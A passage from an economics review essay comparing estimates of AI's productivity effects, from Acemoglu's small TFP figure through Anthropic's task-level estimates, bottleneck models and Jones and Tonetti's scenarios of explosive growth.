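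The elasticity of substitution between tasks barely affects Acemoglu's result, because his inputs are small. With a 4.6% share and a 14.4% cost saving, the exact formula for mobile labor gives a TFP gain of 0.67% if tasks are perfect complements, 0.69% at an elasticity of 0.5 (the value Acemoglu uses elsewhere in his model), and 0.78% at an elasticity of 2. With Anthropic's implied inputs, a fivefold speedup on 6.7% of costs, the gain ranges from 6% to 27% over the same elasticities. A much higher estimate than Acemoglu's therefore requires different inputs or effects he left out.

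### Channels left out of the formula

In Acemoglu's model, AI can take over tasks from workers, make workers better at tasks they keep, improve machines at tasks they already perform, or create new tasks. He counts only the first two. He also leaves out AI's effect on science, because he considers large scientific advances from AI unlikely within ten years.

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Contra Acemoglu on AI* that Acemoglu's estimate leaves out the most important ways AI could raise productivity, including improvements to tasks that are already automated. Electricity, machine tools and Bessemer steel mostly improved processes that were already mechanized, and they brought the fastest growth in US history. Acemoglu excludes such improvements on the grounds that generative AI affects different tasks from earlier digital technology. Tabarrok replies that the technology underlying chatbots is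 already used to train robots and detect credit card fraud.

Hulten's theorem also applies to this channel, since tasks done by machines have a share of costs too. Capital earns 43% of income in Acemoglu's data, so if AI made everything machines do 1% cheaper, TFP would rise by about 0.43%, two-thirds of his total estimate. Neither he nor Tabarrok measures that saving, but setting it to zero is a substantial assumption.

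New tasks are harder to include because they have no initial weight. Acemoglu accepts that they could matter more than savings on existing work. He doesn't estimate the effect of beneficial ones, partly because they are hard to measure and partly because he thinks the industry is concentrating on automation and making money from personal data. For harmful ones, he extrapolates from an experiment on social media and calculates that manipulative products and cyberattacks could add 2% to GDP while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. His 0.66% estimate includes neither figure, but Tabarrok is right that Acemoglu gives little evidence for expecting the bad new tasks to outweigh the good.

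In a blog post on the draft, the economist Tyler Cowen (2024) makes the same complaint about new goods and adds that AI will drive the least productive firms out of business, as international trade does. His point about firms holds to the extent that markets are inefficient, but Acemoglu's model assumes they are efficient.

None of the four estimates includes the benefits of better science. Aghion and Bunel say theirs may be a lower bound for that reason, and Merali says much the same. Cowen points out that if those benefits arrive in years 10 to 15, a ten-year estimate can be accurate but still misleading.

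### How the inputs look in 2026

AI costs have fallen much faster than Acemoglu assumed when he called a decline of 10% a year aggressive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimates a factor of about 13, or a fall of 92% a year.

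The total cost of using AI falls more slowly than the price of models because, as Acemoglu notes, firms also need data and programming, which have not become 13 times cheaper each year. But it is now difficult to defend 23% as the share of exposed tasks that will be profitable to automate over the next decade. If that share rose to 100% and nothing else changed, Acemoglu's formula would give a productivity gain of 2.9%. Also using the time saving of about 45% from Merali's experiment would raise the gain to 4.8%. Falling costs alone therefore cannot bring Acemoglu's estimate up to Anthropic's.

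His judgment about science also looks weaker. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November. That month, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. These large advances came less than three years into the decade, but they affect TFP within it only if such research leads to cheaper or better products in time. Nobody has yet measured whether it does.

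These proofs also don't show that AI has mastered what Acemoglu calls hard tasks. No simple rule leads to a proof, but a computer can check whether one is correct, which isn't possible for most office work. When Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and analysis in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

National statistics do not show which estimate is more accurate. US output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In March, the bureau had reported average growth of 2.2% a year in the current business cycle. Acemoglu's calculation implies that AI adds about 0.1 percentage points a year, and Anthropic's implies 1.8 if adoption proceeds evenly. Either could be consistent with 2.1%, because nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI, and adoption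 may be concentrated later in the decade.

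## Estimates that allow for bottlenecks

All four estimates above add up the gains on separate tasks as if the rest of the economy could always keep pace. Other researchers have tried to measure how much the slow tasks hold back the total gain. The drag they find depends heavily on whether they look for bottlenecks inside jobs, between industries, or across the whole economy as machines gradually take over more work.

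### Tasks within a job

Anthropic (2026) revisited its estimate in January, using a million conversations with Claude and a million records from businesses that run Claude through their own software. It again started from an extra 1.8% a year of labor productivity growth, but this does not confirm the earlier result, because the larger sample contained many rare tasks and the company's economists chose the cutoff for counting them that reproduced 1.8%. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5%. The choice of cutoff affects the estimate more than either of the corrections they made later.

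The first correction accounts for tasks that AI fails to complete. Claude judged whether it had succeeded at each task, and the economists multiplied each task's log gain by its success rate. This lowered the estimate to 1.2% a year for conversations and 1.0% for business use. The method suits cases where workers know in advance which parts of a task AI can handle. Suppose instead that AI cuts an hour-long task to 12 minutes but fails a third of the time, and workers find out only afterward. They spend 12 minutes on every attempt and another hour on each failure, an average of 32 minutes per task. The failures then remove about 60% of the log gain, whereas Anthropic's method would remove a third.

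The second correction treats the tasks in a job as complements. If a task takes up a share $w_i$ of working time and AI speeds it up by a factor $A_i$ (equal to 1 where AI does not help), the whole job speeds up by

$$\left(\sum_i w_i A_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho=\frac{\theta-1}{\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is again the elasticity of substitution. The economists then add up the gains of different occupations with Hulten's theorem, so a slow occupation cannot hold back a fast one.

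At an elasticity of 0.5, the original estimate of 1.8% falls to between 0.7% and 0.9%. Allowing for failures as well gives 0.8% for conversations and 0.6% for business use. At an elasticity of 1.5, the estimate before failures rises to between 2.2% and 2.6%. The estimate for business use changes more in both cases because business use is concentrated in fewer tasks.

The lower figures are probably too low for an elasticity of 0.5, because the formula holds fixed the share of time that people spend on each task, as in the earlier case where labor cannot move. Over ten years, most people can rearrange their work at least partly. If a teacher spends 20% of the week preparing lessons and does it five times as fast with AI, the formula gives a gain of 19%. The gain is 26% if the teacher can spend the freed hours in the classroom.

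### Tasks in a sequence

The formula also ignores the order of tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a series of steps, all of which a firm must complete. A person who uses AI for a single step has to check the result. If AI does several steps in a row (a "chain"), the person checks only the result of the last one.

Their example is a data scientist who fetches data, analyzes it and drafts a report. Suppose that fetching and drafting each take an hour by hand, and the analysis takes 15 minutes. AI gets each step right 90% of the time, a check takes 20 minutes, and the data scientist reruns anything that fails. Using AI for one step then takes about 22 minutes on average, including repeat checks. Someone who considers each step separately would use AI for the two long steps but do the analysis by hand, because that is faster than checking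 AI's version. The work would take about 59 minutes, which is 56% less than doing everything by hand. But if AI does all three steps and the data scientist checks only the report, each attempt succeeds 73% of the time and the work takes about 27 minutes on average, a saving of 80%.

Two jobs with the same share of exposed tasks can therefore gain very different amounts. Experiments that time one task at a time will understate the gain when those tasks are adjacent, because AI can do them in a chain. No chain can form if a meeting or a physical task separates them. The gain can also come in jumps, since a slightly better model may change little until it is reliable enough to make a longer chain worthwhile.

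Demirer and colleagues find that the steps AI performs are adjacent far more often than chance would produce. AI is also more likely to perform similar steps in workflows where it does the neighboring ones, and firms use AI less where the exposed steps are scattered. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so a language model supplied it, but the results also hold for business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. These findings describe where people use AI and do not measure how much time chains save.

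### Industries

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, look for bottlenecks between industries. They project a productivity gain for each of 65 US industries, then enter these gains into a model of the whole economy in which prices and spending adjust. In the model, AI adds up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work. In their 2024 paper for the OECD, *Miracle or Myth?*, they estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points, basing each industry's gain on how exposed its work is, how widely its firms are likely to adopt AI, and how much AI helps with a typical task.

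The 2026 calculation uses 30% for that last input. Filippucci and colleagues reviewed seven studies with an average gain of 37%, or 31% without the three on coding. Some report time saved and others extra output. Converting all the results to extra output raises the average to 57%, which is one reason Filippucci and colleagues consider 30% conservative.

Uneven gains could produce a Baumol effect, as they did in the United States after 1948. Filippucci and colleagues find that this effect is small if households switch readily enough between the products of different industries. They find that it is also small if labor and capital can move freely, because workers can then leave the fast-improving industries for the ones that hold back output.

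Bottlenecks between industries reduce gains much less than bottlenecks within jobs do in Anthropic's estimates, mainly because the productivity gaps are smaller. Suppose half the economy becomes 16% more productive over a decade and the other half 2%. Output rises by 8.8% in a Cobb-Douglas economy. At an elasticity of 0.5, it rises by 8.7% if labor can move between industries and 8.6% if it cannot. For the teacher, the same change in elasticity cut the gain from 38% to 26% if time can move between tasks and 19% if it cannot. The loss from bottlenecks grows roughly with the square of the productivity gap, which is much larger when one task becomes five times faster and another doesn't improve.

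An industry's projected gain averages over tasks that AI speeds up and tasks it does not affect. Calculating that gain by multiplying exposure, adoption and the gain per task assumes that the unaffected tasks do not limit the benefit of speeding up the others. The Baumol effect between industries can therefore be small even if bottlenecks within jobs are large.

The two approaches nevertheless give similar totals. Anthropic's estimate of 0.7–0.9% a year for labor productivity becomes 0.4–0.5% for TFP when multiplied by labor's 0.6 share of income, as in its original method. That is within the OECD paper's range and about half the 2026 maximum.

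### Unlimited software

Jones and Tonetti treat the whole economy as one set of complementary tasks. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. To show how strongly the remaining tasks can limit output, they consider what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share $s$ of GDP. If nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

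$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}}.$$

Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer at an elasticity of 0.5, and less than 1% richer at 0.3, the value they prefer. They also apply the formula to all cognitive labor, which they put at a third of GDP. The gain from unlimited cognitive labor would be less than 20% at an elasticity of 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 238% at 0.75.

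These figures are low partly because they assume "nothing else changed", so the people who used to do the work produce nothing afterward. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the exponent would be $1/(1-\theta)$, as in the ceiling derived earlier for mobile labor. At an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by 78%. The true figure would be in between, because many of the people who moved, such as accountants who became electricians, would be less productive in the new work.

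### How complementary tasks are

These results depend on an elasticity that economists know only roughly. Acemoglu takes his value of 0.5 from Anders Humlum's research on industrial robots. Jones and Tonetti base their 0.3 on studies of substitution between capital and labor. A review of that literature found an average of 0.3, while two more recent studies found 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because firms also substitute capital for labor by giving machines new tasks. Kwa's calculation for Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, suggested an elasticity of at least 0.5 between coding and other research. None of these studies measures substitution between tasks in ordinary office work done with AI.

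Computers provide a less direct test. If tasks are complements, the share of income that goes to computing should fall as computing gets cheaper. Jones and Tonetti report that the share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of US business income during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, despite enormous growth in computing power.

The fall since 2000 suggests an elasticity below 1, but not necessarily one as low as 0.3. If computing had become ten times cheaper relative to everything else after 2000, with no new uses for computers, an elasticity of 0.3 would have reduced its share to about 0.9%. A drop to 3.0% implies an elasticity of about 0.84, and a larger fall in price would imply one even closer to 1. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the low elasticity can still be right if computers kept taking over new tasks, because this would keep their share from falling as far.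 We can't tell which explanation is right from the share alone. The data come from a 2024 release, so they leave out much of the recent surge in spending on computing for AI.

### Automation since 1950

For a single decade, the set of tasks that machines can do may not change much. Over longer periods it does, and Jones and Tonetti find that this change accounts for most past productivity growth. In their March 2026 draft, the figures for US private business from 1950 to 2023 are

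$$\underbrace{1.2\%}_{\text{TFP growth}} \approx \underbrace{-0.1\%}_{\substack{\text{people improving,}\\ \text{and other sources}}} + \underbrace{0.35}_{\substack{\text{capital's share}\\ \text{of income}}} \times \underbrace{3.6\%}_{\substack{\text{machines' extra}\\ \text{improvement}}}.$$

This is Hulten's theorem applied to two producers, machines and people. Each year, machines became at least 3.6 percentage points better at their tasks relative to people at theirs, and the theorem weights that difference by capital's share of income. Handing a task to a machine adds nothing at first, because firms switch when the machine and the person cost the same. The benefit comes later, because the machine keeps improving at the task and a person would not have.

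If machines had kept improving but had never taken over a task that people still did in 1950, the weight, capital's share of income, would have fallen almost to zero by 2023. It was actually 42%. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. A forecast that fixes the list of tasks AI can do therefore leaves out what was historically the main source of growth, although this omission matters less over ten years than over seventy.

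The weak point is how Jones and Tonetti measured automation. They had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and estimate what fraction of each task machines performed in different decades. These estimates implied that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, the minimum advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the finding would disappear. The result also depends on the elasticity. The minimum share of lost growth is 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 and 134% at 0.5, and a share above 100% means that productivity would have fallen.

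### Simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research, and the research improves the machines further. If machines improve at their historical pace, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

In their other scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These estimates are still changing. In slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) raised the growth figure for this scenario to 13%.

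Both scenarios use the same elasticity, so the difference comes from how fast machines improve and take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback in a single number, and growth explodes when it exceeds 1. That number is 2.06 in the computer scenario and 0.95, just below the threshold, in the historical one. Growth in the historical scenario would still reach 19% a year, but only after a very long time.

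In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) considers the model a reasonable account of past growth but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, whereas real companies would have a strong incentive to direct research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no AI workers whose numbers companies can increase by investing. It assigns each task to either a person or a machine, so it leaves out tools that help people work faster, such as an AI assistant for a nurse, even though these could speed up the tasks that hold back growth. Coey has not built a model with these features, so it is unclear how much they would change the forecast.

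Bayesian Investor gives a more confident reply in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepting most of the framework but expecting robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030. Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the bottlenecks are no longer human labor. But the elasticity would still matter, because a shortage of energy, which the post lists among the expected remaining limits, can hold back output just as a shortage of human labor can. Machines can expand the energy supply, however, while people in Jones and Tonetti's model improve at their tasks by only 0.5% a year.

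Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5% of research tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) likewise finds that growth can explode even when tasks are strongly complementary, because data does not wear out and helps machines take over more tasks.

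Jones and Tonetti would not dispute that an explosion is possible, since their own faster scenario ends in one. The disagreement is over timing, and the six-year result starts from the point at which software research is fully automated. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives another reason for delay. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Millions of AI researchers would help only as far as they could divide the work into useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results.
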